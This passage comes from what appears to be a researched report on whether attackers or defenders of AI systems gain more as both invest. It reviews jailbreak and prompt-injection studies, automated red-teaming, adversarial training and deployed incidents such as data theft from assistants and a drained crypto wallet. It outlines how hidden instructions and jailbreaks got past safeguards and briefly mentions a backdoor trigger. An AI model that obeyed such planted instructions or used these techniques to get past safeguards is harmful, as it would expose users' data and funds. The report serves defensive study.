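The tests also helped attackers, for example by showing them each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service could hide. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks, but the experiments included no equivalent of closing an attacker's account. Three of the four filters were also small classifiers trained on known attacks. Anthropic's newest classifiers are filters too, and its bounty on them produced only one serious break. The failure of the tested filters therefore does not show that filtering in general cannot work, and Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

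### Persistence and adaptation

In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li measured how much extra rounds help an attacker. They had three AI models attack three others in 21 scenarios, for 945 contests in total. Attackers won 0 to 1 percent of the contests when only their first message counted. Over 15 rounds, in which they could read each reply and change their approach, attackers won 8.3 to 19.0 percent, depending on the defending model.

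Adaptation need not explain the whole increase, because even an attacker who learns nothing is more likely to succeed in 15 attempts than in one. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 14 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^15).

In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's paper on its automated attacker, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) separate the effects of persistence and adaptation. In one experiment, they gave two attackers the same number of queries. The first made independent attempts, and the second revised its attack after each response. More queries helped both, but the second succeeded in more test cases, especially when it had many queries.

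The defending models in Jain and colleagues' contests had no memory of earlier rounds. A company running a real agent could notice 14 failed attacks from the same sender, so the 15-round figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve against a well-monitored system.

The defenders' weaknesses also differed a good deal. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 60 percent of its contests while GPT-5.4 and Gemini each lost 7 percent, though each figure comes from only 15 contests. The three attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them alone. A developer who tests an agent with only one attacking model will probably miss many flaws that another model would find.

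### Doubling both budgets

Garfinkel and Dafoe theorized about what might happen when attackers and defenders both invest more. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured what happens, using computing power as the unit of investment for both sides.

Most of the tests used classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and ordinary email. An attack succeeded if it made the classifier mislabel a text that it had previously labeled correctly, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. The classifiers came from two families of open models. The larger family, Pythia, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, a factor of about 1,500.

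The defense was adversarial training, which worked like this:

1. Attack the current model on 200 training examples.
2. Add the attacked examples to a growing pool.
3. Train the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some ordinary.
4. Repeat, making the attack stronger as the model improves.

On several tasks, five rounds cut the share of texts on which attacks succeeded from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds cut it to below 5 percent. The models generally stayed as accurate on ordinary text.

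Howe and colleagues then estimated how much computing power an attacker needed to succeed on 2 percent of texts after each amount of adversarial training. They plotted the attacker's computing power against the defender's, with both on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a plot means that

attack compute = k × (defense compute)^s

where k is a constant and s is the slope of the line. If the slope is 1, an attacker has to double its spending whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 for every model they studied, so the attacker could keep up by spending proportionally less.

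Suppose the slope is 0.5. If the defender doubles its computing power ten times, it uses 1,024 times as much as before. To keep its success rate at 2 percent, the attacker needs only 1,024^0.5, or 32 times as much, which is five doublings. An attacker who also doubled ten times would have 32 times as much as it needed, and its success rate would rise above 2 percent, as version 3 of the claim predicts. With a slope of 0.8, the attacker would need eight doublings, so the same pattern would appear more slowly.

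The slope does not show whether version 2 is true, because it compares percentages, while version 2 compares amounts. In the spam test, for example, an attack that used a millionth of the computing power needed to pretrain the model worked on half the emails before adversarial training. After the defender used ten times as much computing power as the attack on adversarial training, the same attack worked on less than 10 percent of them.

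The attacker spends less than the defender on a single email but has to spend that amount again for each new one, while the defender spends once to protect every email. An attacker who tried more than ten emails would have spent more than the defender. Attacking more emails multiplies the attacker's total spending without changing the slope, so version 3 can hold here even when the attacker spends more in total.

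Howe and colleagues' results are the most direct evidence for version 3, but they cover a narrow case. The researchers tested three attacks, and the most important one requires access to the model's internal workings, which someone attacking a hosted chatbot does not have. They measured only one kind of defense, and they suggest that a more efficient form of adversarial training might change the slopes in the defender's favor.

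The experiment also favored the defender, who knew which attack to train against. The slope was worse for defenders when the attacker used an unfamiliar method. Larger models resisted a slightly altered attack fairly well, but no model of any size reliably resisted one that differed more.

### Spending more on a larger model

A defender with a growing budget would probably move to a larger model rather than keep training the same one, and that might reverse the result.

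Size alone did not reliably protect models in Howe and colleagues' tests. On movie reviews, one attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. On spam, though, a larger model could be easier to fool than one with a fiftieth as many parameters.

Adversarial training gave larger models a clearer benefit. They needed fewer rounds than small models to reach the same level of robustness, although each round took more computing power. Attacking them also took more computing power, because the attacker had to run the model to test each attempt. As models grew, the balance of computing power shifted in the defender's favor. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computing power than defending it.

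A later analysis of their data supports this. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, published the analysis plan before looking at the results, then estimated how much adversarial training each Pythia model needed to hold one fixed attack to a 10 percent success rate on spam. The computing power required grew as the model's size to the power of 0.60 (95 percent interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. As a share of the computing power used for pretraining, it fell from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

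The cost of that fixed attack grows in direct proportion to the model's size. A model ten times as large therefore raises the attacker's cost tenfold and the defender's only about fourfold. If the defender doubles its spending and moves to a model large enough to absorb it, the attacker has to spend about 3.2 times as much (2^(1/0.60)). The slope across models is then about 1.7, even though the slope for each model is below 1.

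This calculation leaves out the cost of building the larger model. Pretraining costs for these models also grow in proportion to size, so if they count as a security expense, the defender's costs rise about as fast as the attacker's and neither side gains. A developer who wanted the larger model anyway, to sell a better product, could reasonably leave out the pretraining costs.

The estimate may also be too favorable to large models. The smaller models trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably made defending them appear to take more compute. Among the four smallest, which followed the same procedure, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to support a conclusion. The largest model in the analysis had 2.6 billion parameters, so applying the trend to a leading chatbot requires extrapolating far beyond the data.

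Training against a much weaker attack gave small models some protection from the stronger one, but the stronger attack still succeeded at least 15 percent of the time at every model size, above the 10 percent target. Canale found something similar with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears when the input contains a particular trigger. A defender who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor with 128 to 256 training examples. Without that knowledge, 4,096 examples failed to remove it from four of five models. Knowing what the attack looks like may help a defender more than additional training does.

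### The long record of image classifiers

Researchers have spent more than a decade on a simpler version of the problem, in which they try to make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that a person would still recognize it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call this a toy problem and note that it remains largely unsolved. They expect the problem to be harder still for language models, because an attacker can type anything instead of being limited to small changes, and because researchers often disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

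Defenses have fallen short despite many attempts to build them. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on one public leaderboard of robust classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and studies how much accuracy such models lose on ordinary images. That loss is one drawback of defense, much like a cautious chatbot's refusal of harmless requests.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether enough computing power would solve the CIFAR-10 problem. Their projections leveled off at about 90 percent accuracy on attacked pictures. People also scored about 90 percent, because roughly a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer matched their original labels. Some of the errors counted as failures of defense were therefore caused by the test itself.

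Even so, they estimated that matching human robustness would take about 10^30 calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues note that simple programs that need little computation reliably break defenses for image classifiers. With the methods available in 2024, the final improvements needed to reach human robustness would have required vastly more computation than attackers were using. This is good evidence for version 2 in that setting.

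Language models may be easier to defend than image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues found that automated attacks on language models are slow and expensive, and that skilled people often do better. Rando and colleagues mention a counterargument to their own view, which is that an image classifier has to give the right answer for every picture, while a chatbot's safeguards only have to prevent certain behavior. A chatbot can refuse a suspicious request, although refusing too often makes it less useful.

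### Stronger attackers against stronger targets

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) compared the two sides by the capability of their models rather than by computing power. They removed the safeguards from 22 open models and used those models to attack 29 targets, testing more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The success rate was the share of 50 forbidden requests for which at least one of up to 25 attempts worked, using the best of four attack methods.

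More capable models were better attackers. For most targets, success fell gradually as the target's capability approached the attacker's, then quickly once the target was ahead. Panfilov and colleagues summarized the pattern with a curve based on scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a skilled human would score 89.8 percent on the test. By this formula, that person would succeed on about 31 percent of requests against a model with the same score, 11 percent against one that scored 95 percent, and 2 percent against one that scored 98 percent.

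The curve depends only on the gap between attacker and target, so the predicted success rate stays the same if both improve by the same amount. An older system becomes easier to attack when a stronger open-weight model appears, even if the system hasn't changed.

There are good reasons to doubt the forecast for human attackers. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, probably because Meta had trained them heavily for safety. Panfilov and colleagues excluded all four when fitting the curve used for the forecast. Davies also found that capability only weakly predicts how well models resist expert jailbreakers. Human attackers also apply what they learn from one successful attack to the next, which the four automated methods did not do.

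Newer models are not always harder to break. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Claude models against the same two families of attack. The attacks succeeded in 2.72 percent of attempts on Fable 5, 5.76 percent on Opus 4.8, and 8.19 percent on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

A more capable model is also more useful to an attacker who manages to jailbreak it. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and found that Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its performance on five benchmarks. Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, lost only 7.7 percent when it used the most reasoning. Greater capability may therefore make a successful jailbreak both less likely and more damaging.

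### Attackers that train for the job

A general test like MMLU-Pro does not measure what a model learns from practicing attacks. OpenAI made GPT-Red by training a copy of GPT-5.5 specifically to find attacks. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded far more often than GPT-5.5 or the human participants. In ten separate data theft tests, the two models did about equally well on the easy cases, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

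OpenAI used roughly as much computing power on GPT-Red as it uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model, which makes the project the closest equivalent to Howe and colleagues' experiment at the scale of a leading developer. Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker and several defending models at the same time, so that each side had to respond to the other's progress. In a smaller controlled trial, defenders that faced a learning attacker improved faster and became more robust than those that faced an attacker with fixed abilities.

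Wallace and colleagues later used GPT-Red to attack a series of OpenAI's models in the competition scenarios. Its success rate fell with each generation, to below 4 percent of attempts against GPT-5.6. They gave GPT-Red repeated access to each model and switched off the model's usual protections, so a real attacker would probably have done worse. GPT-5.6 did less well on strong attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of its training, resisting between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of them. Howe and colleagues' small classifiers were also weak against unfamiliar attacks.

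These results show that a developer with enough computing power can greatly improve its models' defenses. They do not test version 3, because GPT-Red stayed the same while the defending models improved. To plot a line like Howe and colleagues', OpenAI would have to increase the attacker's computing power along with the defender's and measure how much the attacker needed to keep its success rate steady.

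### Paying for more reasoning

A defender can also use its computing power when a request arrives, by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on two early OpenAI reasoning models. More reasoning lowered the success rate of a variety of attacks, in many cases to nearly zero, without adversarial training. In some important cases, however, extra reasoning made no difference.

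Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning also made smaller open models harder to attack, but only when the attacker could not see the reasoning. When the attacker could read it, more reasoning consistently made the models easier to attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, so it would benefit developers who have invested in adversarial training more than those who have not.

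The developer pays for this protection on every request, including harmless ones. Suppose extra reasoning costs one cent per request and a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. The developer pays $10,000 a day, or $100 per attack, while an attacker might pay only a few cents per attempt, which would give the attacker a clear advantage. But customers often want a model to reason for longer because its answers are better, and when they are already paying for that, the added security costs the developer almost nothing.

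## Attacks recorded against deployed AI systems

An attack in a laboratory succeeds when the model follows the attacker's instructions. A criminal also has to get money or information from the attack and avoid getting caught. Tests alone can't settle version 4 of the claim, that losses from attacks grow faster than the use of AI systems, because those losses depend on what criminals manage to do.

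News about attacks on AI often mixes three counts: demonstrations by researchers that they could have attacked a product, detections by security companies of text that looks like an attack, and attacks that harmed people who never agreed to a test. Many demonstrations and detections have been recorded, but few harmful attacks.

### Flaws that researchers found first

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. It would have let an outsider extract data without the user clicking on anything. The firm Aim Security found it in January 2025 and told Microsoft, which had repaired its servers by May, according to Value the Markets' *Microsoft Addresses Critical EchoLeak Vulnerability in M365 Copilot AI*. The flaw became public in June with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft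 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, but judged that an attacker could automate the attack, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that published ways to break AI agents during a period of about ten days in July 2026. One of them, Manifold Security, found two flaws in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Manifold reported them on May 21 and heard back the next day, but TechRadar reported that both remained in the version released on July 7. The Hacker News (2026) found no patch as of July 14.

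An attacker could use the flaws only through another browser extension the victim had installed, and by default the victim had to approve the task before Claude carried it out. The first flaw was a missing check in ordinary code, so the usual argument that nobody can fully fix prompt injection doesn't explain the delay.

Grok's developer, xAI, was similarly slow to fix a flaw. On August 20, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that an attack on Grok could still steal users' chats, although researchers had told xAI about it in June. Microsoft took longer to fix EchoLeak, but did so before the public knew about it. The flaws in Claude for Chrome and Grok were public while still unfixed, which is more dangerous.

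The number of demonstrations depends heavily on how many researchers are looking for them, and researchers who try to hijack an agent and fail seldom publish. More demonstrations therefore add to the already strong support for version 1 but provide little information about losses.

### Attempts on the web and in company traffic

Several groups have looked for prompt injections that other people wrote. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a colleague searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of these attacks. They then checked the matches for tutorials and news articles that only discussed such attacks, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. Google searched several monthly editions of the same archive and sorted the matches with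 its Gemini model, then with human reviewers.

*Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes prompt injections the company detected on websites. Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* covers the prompts the company observed through its security products.

| Source | What it counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Pages with instructions for AI systems | 1.2 billion pages | 9,676, or about 8 per million |
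| Khodayari and colleagues | Instructions meant to steal data | 15,387 confirmed instructions from all sources | 13 |
| Google | Malicious instructions | Monthly editions of 2–3 billion pages | Up 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Unit 42 | Instructions to destroy data | Its own detections | 14.2% |
| Check Point | Long malicious inputs | Everything it observed | Up about fivefold from March to May 2026, to nearly 1% |

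Traps for AI agents appear on only 8 web pages per million, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with them.

Most of the instructions also have nothing to do with theft. More than half of those that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed are meant to make an AI system produce garbage. About 4,100 are meant to stop AI companies from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 are meant to expose bots. Site operators wrote 78 percent of the instructions, often to defend their sites against AI scrapers.

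The instructions also seldom worked. In 5,200 trials, the researchers had 13 models summarize pages that contained them. Smaller models obeyed up to 8 percent of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. But the survey searched for typical phrases, which would miss attacks in unusual wording, so it probably undercounts the most skilled attackers.

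Google found only a few attempts at data theft, and the example it published was a website author's experiment. It saw little sign that attackers were using the stronger methods researchers had published in 2025.

Unit 42 found a higher share of destructive instructions than Khodayari and colleagues, who put only about 1 percent (157 of 15,387) in the category that includes commands to delete files or databases. The gap may simply reflect where each group looked, since Unit 42 concentrates on malicious sites. Unit 42 also rates severity by what the attacker requests, because it has little information about which attacks succeed. One case it rates critical is a visible notice in the footer of a personal website. Its main discovery was a scam advertisement with hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve the ad, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed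 reviewer.

Criminals are interested, though. In July 2026, the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

### Whether detections grew faster than use

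Check Point's fivefold increase is the most striking growth figure. It is a rate, so a larger number of prompts would not produce it. But Check Point notes that as companies adopted agents, prompts came to include large blocks of web pages, documents and output from other tools.

Longer prompts can raise the rate of detections even if attackers do nothing new. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless passage in 1,000. It would flag about 0.2 percent of harmless prompts that contain two passages and about 1 percent of those that contain ten. The rate for short prompts would stay flat, as it did in Check Point's data.

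The same thing happens even if every detection is correct. An agent that reads ten web pages per prompt instead of two will encounter about five times as many injections, even if injections are no more common on the web. Some of the increase may well come from new attacks, but the published rates can't show how much.

Check Point's marketing piece *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* states that indirect prompt injections "rose fivefold", a stronger claim than the company makes in its report. For the report, Check Point measured long malicious inputs and called the pattern consistent with prompt injection becoming a practical threat.

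Google's 32 percent increase took three months, a rate that would triple the number in a year. Some of the increase could come from differences in size between the monthly editions. A few site owners can also have a large effect on the total, because the 9,676 pages in the other survey came from only 285 sites. If agents visited twice as many pages in February as in November, malicious instructions per visit fell by about a third. Public figures for agent use in those months are hard to find, so neither increase shows that attempts grew faster than use.

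### Confirmed harm

The clearest case of a hijacked agent leading to an attack on other people involves Cline, a popular AI coding tool. Its developers used an AI bot to sort bug reports. The researcher Adnan Khan found that an outsider could hijack the bot and tried to warn the developers. According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the developers ignored his last email, sent on February 7, 2026. Khan published the flaw on February 9, and they removed the vulnerable bot about 30 minutes later.

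On February 17, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the exposure lasted about eight hours. The unauthorized version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for, but Cline says it delivered no malicious code. The figure in the title of grith.ai's post, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), is based on roughly 4,000 downloads, some of which may have been on the same machine.

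Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the attacker exploited the same flaw eight days after Khan published it. But the incident tracker isotope13 explains that the maintainers had already removed the bot by then, without revoking the credential it exposed. The timeline also records suspicious activity on January 31, so the attacker may have stolen the credential before the maintainers removed the bot and still been able to use it afterward.

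In the other well-documented case, on May 4, 2026, an attacker tricked Grok and a trading bot into transferring cryptocurrency tokens out of a wallet linked to Grok. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. According to ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection*, they were worth about $175,000, and 80 percent of the funds came back after people identified and contacted the attacker, which would leave a loss of about $35,000.

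Jailbreaks have contributed to larger crimes. Check Point describes a breach of the Mexican government in which the attacker first jailbroke an AI coding agent, and reports that criminal forums now sell ready-made jailbreak kits for such agents. But the damage in the Mexican breach came from an attack carried out with AI, and it is hard to say how much of it the jailbreak caused, since the attacker might have succeeded with a less restricted model.

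Two cases from a single year are far too few to show a trend, but they show that prompt injection has caused real harm and that the confirmed losses are tiny compared with the attention it gets.

### What the counts leave out

We may know about the Cline and Grok cases because both left public records. The unauthorized version of Cline appeared in a public software registry, and the tokens moved on a public blockchain. If an agent sends one email to a stranger, there is no public record, and the company that owns the mailbox may never notice, or may notice and prefer not to disclose it.

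Some attacks are very hard for victims to notice. Check Point cites Microsoft's discovery of 50 cases in which 31 companies hid instructions behind "Summarize with AI" links, telling the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. A customer who later gets a slightly biased recommendation has no reason to suspect an attack, and nobody would record the harm. The true number of harmful attacks is therefore higher than the confirmed number, but these sources give no good way to estimate how much higher.

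Check Point and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against the attacks they count, and Unit 42's article lists the products that would help. This doesn't make their data false, but it gives them a reason to exaggerate by choosing the most alarming number and by putting attempts in headlines, where readers will take them for harm. Rallies' *Check Point Finds 78% AI Incidents and 51-Point Security Enforcement Gap* summarizes a Check Point survey that found 78 percent of organizations had "confirmed or suspected" AI-related security incidents. That figure combines events that happened with events that may not have, and "AI-related" could cover an employee pasting a secret into a chatbot.

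Google's warning is more interesting because Google sells AI agents and so has an incentive to play down attacks. It found mostly pranks and experiments, but still expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper.

### Why most vulnerable users escape

PromptArmor hijacked even the leading agents in 2 to 10 percent of its tests, so missing reports alone don't explain why there are so few known victims. Similarly, attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of the recorded flaws in ordinary software.

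Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research offered an answer in 2011, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*. They wanted to know why most internet users come to no harm in a given year despite their bad security habits. Their answer is that someone who attacks people in bulk pays for the failures as well as the successes. A mass attack makes money only if

success rate × gain per success > cost per target

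One of their examples is a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. Suppose learning a dog's name costs $5, one name in 1,000 opens an account, and an open account yields $500. The attacker spends $5 per person to earn an average of 50 cents. The customer with the bad password is vulnerable but fairly safe, because the attacker can't find that customer without researching about 999 others.

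Criminals have limited time, so they will choose the attack that pays best, and an easier one may reach the same victims first. Check Point describes a campaign that collected login details for AI services from more than 30,000 files that developers had accidentally left exposed online. A thief who can get login details that way has little reason to learn how to hijack agents.

AI agents change each part of an attacker's profit calculation. Suppose a criminal plants hidden instructions that 100,000 agents read, and 1 percent follow them. If 5 percent of those can make payments without approval, and each payment is worth $200, the attack earns $10,000. It loses money if the pages, visitors and money laundering cost $15,000. If 20 percent can make payments without approval, the attack earns $40,000 and becomes profitable, even though no model has become easier to hijack. If better training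 then cuts the share that follow the instructions from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the attack earns $4,000 and loses money again.

Automation reduces the cost per target. If an AI agent can look up a dog's name for 5 cents, the attack on bank customers pays after all. Some attempts on AI systems are already that cheap. In Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, a bank transfer of €0.02 was enough to make the assistant of a large digital bank show a customer a phishing message. At that price, an attacker who earned €500 from one transfer in 10,000 would take in more than twice what the transfers cost. (The attacker would also need thousands of account numbers, and a bank might well notice thousands of strange two-cent transfers.)

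*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that the firm Sublime Security detected in October 2026. The emails asked financial controllers to pay about $88,000 and also carried hidden text for any AI agent that read the mail. The criminals were sending the emails anyway, so adding the text cost them almost nothing. Florêncio and Herley's condition therefore applies only to that extra cost, and an attack that hardly ever works can meet it.

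Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* also points out that when one step of an attack becomes cheap, the remaining steps still limit the attacker. Someone has to move the stolen money, easy victims run out, and each attempt gives defenders another chance to notice. The risk of being noticed limits attackers most when the agent runs on a developer's own servers. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the instructions in their survey, and such repetitive text is fairly easy to filter. AI also makes ordinary phishing cheaper, which gives attackers less reason to use prompt injection.

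The old reassurance therefore still mostly holds for people whose agents can only read public web pages. It is weaker for people whose agents have passwords or can spend money, and it gets weaker as more of these users turn off the approval step.

The argument does not cover an attacker who picks a single rich target. The thief who emptied the Grok-linked wallet could look up its balance beforehand and didn't need the attack to be profitable on average across thousands of wallets. The argument also assumes that each successful attack has one victim, but the attacker who got Cline's credential reached everyone who installed the tool that morning.

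## Whether repairs last, and what the software record predicts for AI

How much an attacker can earn from an attack depends partly on how long it keeps working. In Anderson's example, each repair permanently fixed one bug. An AI developer may be able to fix many flaws with one repair, but it also replaces its models every few months, and a new model can bring old flaws back.

### Repairing code and retraining a model

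To fix a bug in ordinary software, a programmer usually changes a few lines in a known place and can add a test that fails if the bug returns. Later versions normally keep the fix because developers build each version on the one before. OpenBSD became safer this way over many years.

A jailbreak has no such location, so the developer retrains the model on examples of the attack, and only testing shows how many related attacks this blocks. A new model trained from scratch doesn't keep the repaired parameters. The developer can reuse the training examples but has to test the new model too.

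| | Ordinary software | Hosted AI model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a repair changes | Specific lines of code | The model's behavior, or a filter around the model | The behavior of the next model the developer publishes |
| What happens to it at the next version | Developers normally keep the corrected code | The developer has to train the new model again, but can keep the filter | The developer has to train the new model again |
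| Who installs it | Often the owner of each device | The developer, for all users at once | Whoever decides to download the new version |

Ordinary software does worse at delivering fixes. *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research (not the jailbreak survey with the same short title), examined 1,417 security advisories. The median time from a report to a released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Some fixes must then pass through other projects before they reach users. *Aftershock* (2026) followed repairs from the Linux kernel to Android, which uses its own copies of that kernel, and on to people's phones. In all eight cases where a repair reached a phone, it took more than 60 days, and in four it took more than 180. The sample is small, but an attacker could read the published Linux fix throughout each delay.

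A company that hosts its own model can skip this last stage, as OpenAI did when it gave its retrained browser agent to all Atlas users. Repairs to a hosted system also don't always involve the model. The UK's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led to ordinary engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of the classifiers that detect misuse. Engineering fixes and classifiers can stay in use after the model they were made for is replaced.

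### What a new model does to old jailbreaks

Replacing a model might disrupt attackers even if the developer repairs nothing, because the new model may have different weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 small models of a billion parameters each. They started with 75 models from separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They then made two versions of each by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order, and tried about 3,200 jailbreak prompts on all 150.

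Models from the same pretraining run had almost identical weaknesses. The prompt-by-prompt correlation between attack success rates on two such models was 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67 percent of pairs from the same run, but in only 27 percent of pairs from different runs.

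This helps defenders only a little. Chang and colleagues also took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from another pretraining run, where the prompts still worked about 93 percent as often. An attacker whose favorite template stops being the best can try the other 90 in an afternoon.

So new pretraining alone probably does little to stop the strongest jailbreaks. If old jailbreaks fail on new commercial models, it is more likely because developers have trained the models better or added filters. The choice of training data accounted for about half of the variation between the small models in how often they broke, though this estimate is very uncertain (the 95 percent interval runs from 12 to 70 percent). These models were also thousands of times smaller than a leading chatbot, and nobody trained them against specific attacks between runs.

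### How long public jailbreaks keep working

Early evidence comes from ChatGPT. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected jailbreaks people had shared online and tested them on three versions of GPT-3.5. They worked about equally well on the March and June 2023 versions. On the November version, about 71 percent of the prompts from the largest communities, including those that had worked best before, succeeded less than a tenth of the time. Three prompts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

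The November version also refused harmless questions, such as a simple sum, when they were placed inside one of the old jailbreak prompts. OpenAI had apparently taught the system to recognize the jailbreak text rather than the harmful request inside it. This is a quick way to block a widely copied prompt, but an attacker may be able to get around it by writing a new one.

Published attack methods also become less effective. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 of them on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within one developer's family. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested four older attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, and each failed on all 50 harmful requests. The paper's own, newer attack worked much less often on Sol than on earlier models, but it still sometimes succeeded, even though its creators had reported it and OpenAI had since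 updated its models.

xAI's record looks different. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal changes, though it did not measure the rate.

An attack's wording seems to stop working long before its underlying mechanism does. When Timm and colleagues assembled their 67 techniques for FAR.AI's leaderboard, they rewrote most of the public ones because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts in circulation. The mechanisms still broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro many times. The techniques can also be combined in more than 100 million ways, so developers have to block the mechanisms, since blocking 1,000 combinations a day would take over 270 years.

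### How much one repair closes

Anthropic researchers and others tested whether a developer can do that from very little information. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, imagined a developer that notices a new jailbreak in use and reacts at once. The method that worked best had these steps:

1. Take one successful example of each of six attack strategies.
2. Have a language model write 1,000 variations for each strategy.
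3. Train a filter on the variations, together with ordinary requests.
4. Attack again, with new attacks of the same kinds and with altered versions that the filter has never seen.

New attacks of the same kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and the altered versions less than 1/15 as often, an average reduction of 93.6 percent. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests. The repair generalized very well for one based on six examples. But Peng and colleagues prepared the altered versions in advance. An attacker who could keep adjusting an attack until the filter missed it would probably have done better, as adaptive attackers have against most other published defenses. The developer also has to notice a jailbreak before repairing it, and until then the attacker can use it freely.

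*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly such a filter goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests arranged by date from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first. Nine months later, it missed 5.5 percent of the jailbreaks then in circulation, a mix of new and older ones.

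Retraining the detector every week cut the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period from 4 percent to 0.3 percent, with one harmless request in 1,000 wrongly flagged. The detector was retrained on its own classifications, so nobody had to label new examples after the first month. This worked because public jailbreaks changed slowly in 2023 and nobody writing them was trying to beat this particular detector. Piet and colleagues added a second system to catch completely new kinds of attack, which self-training would miss.

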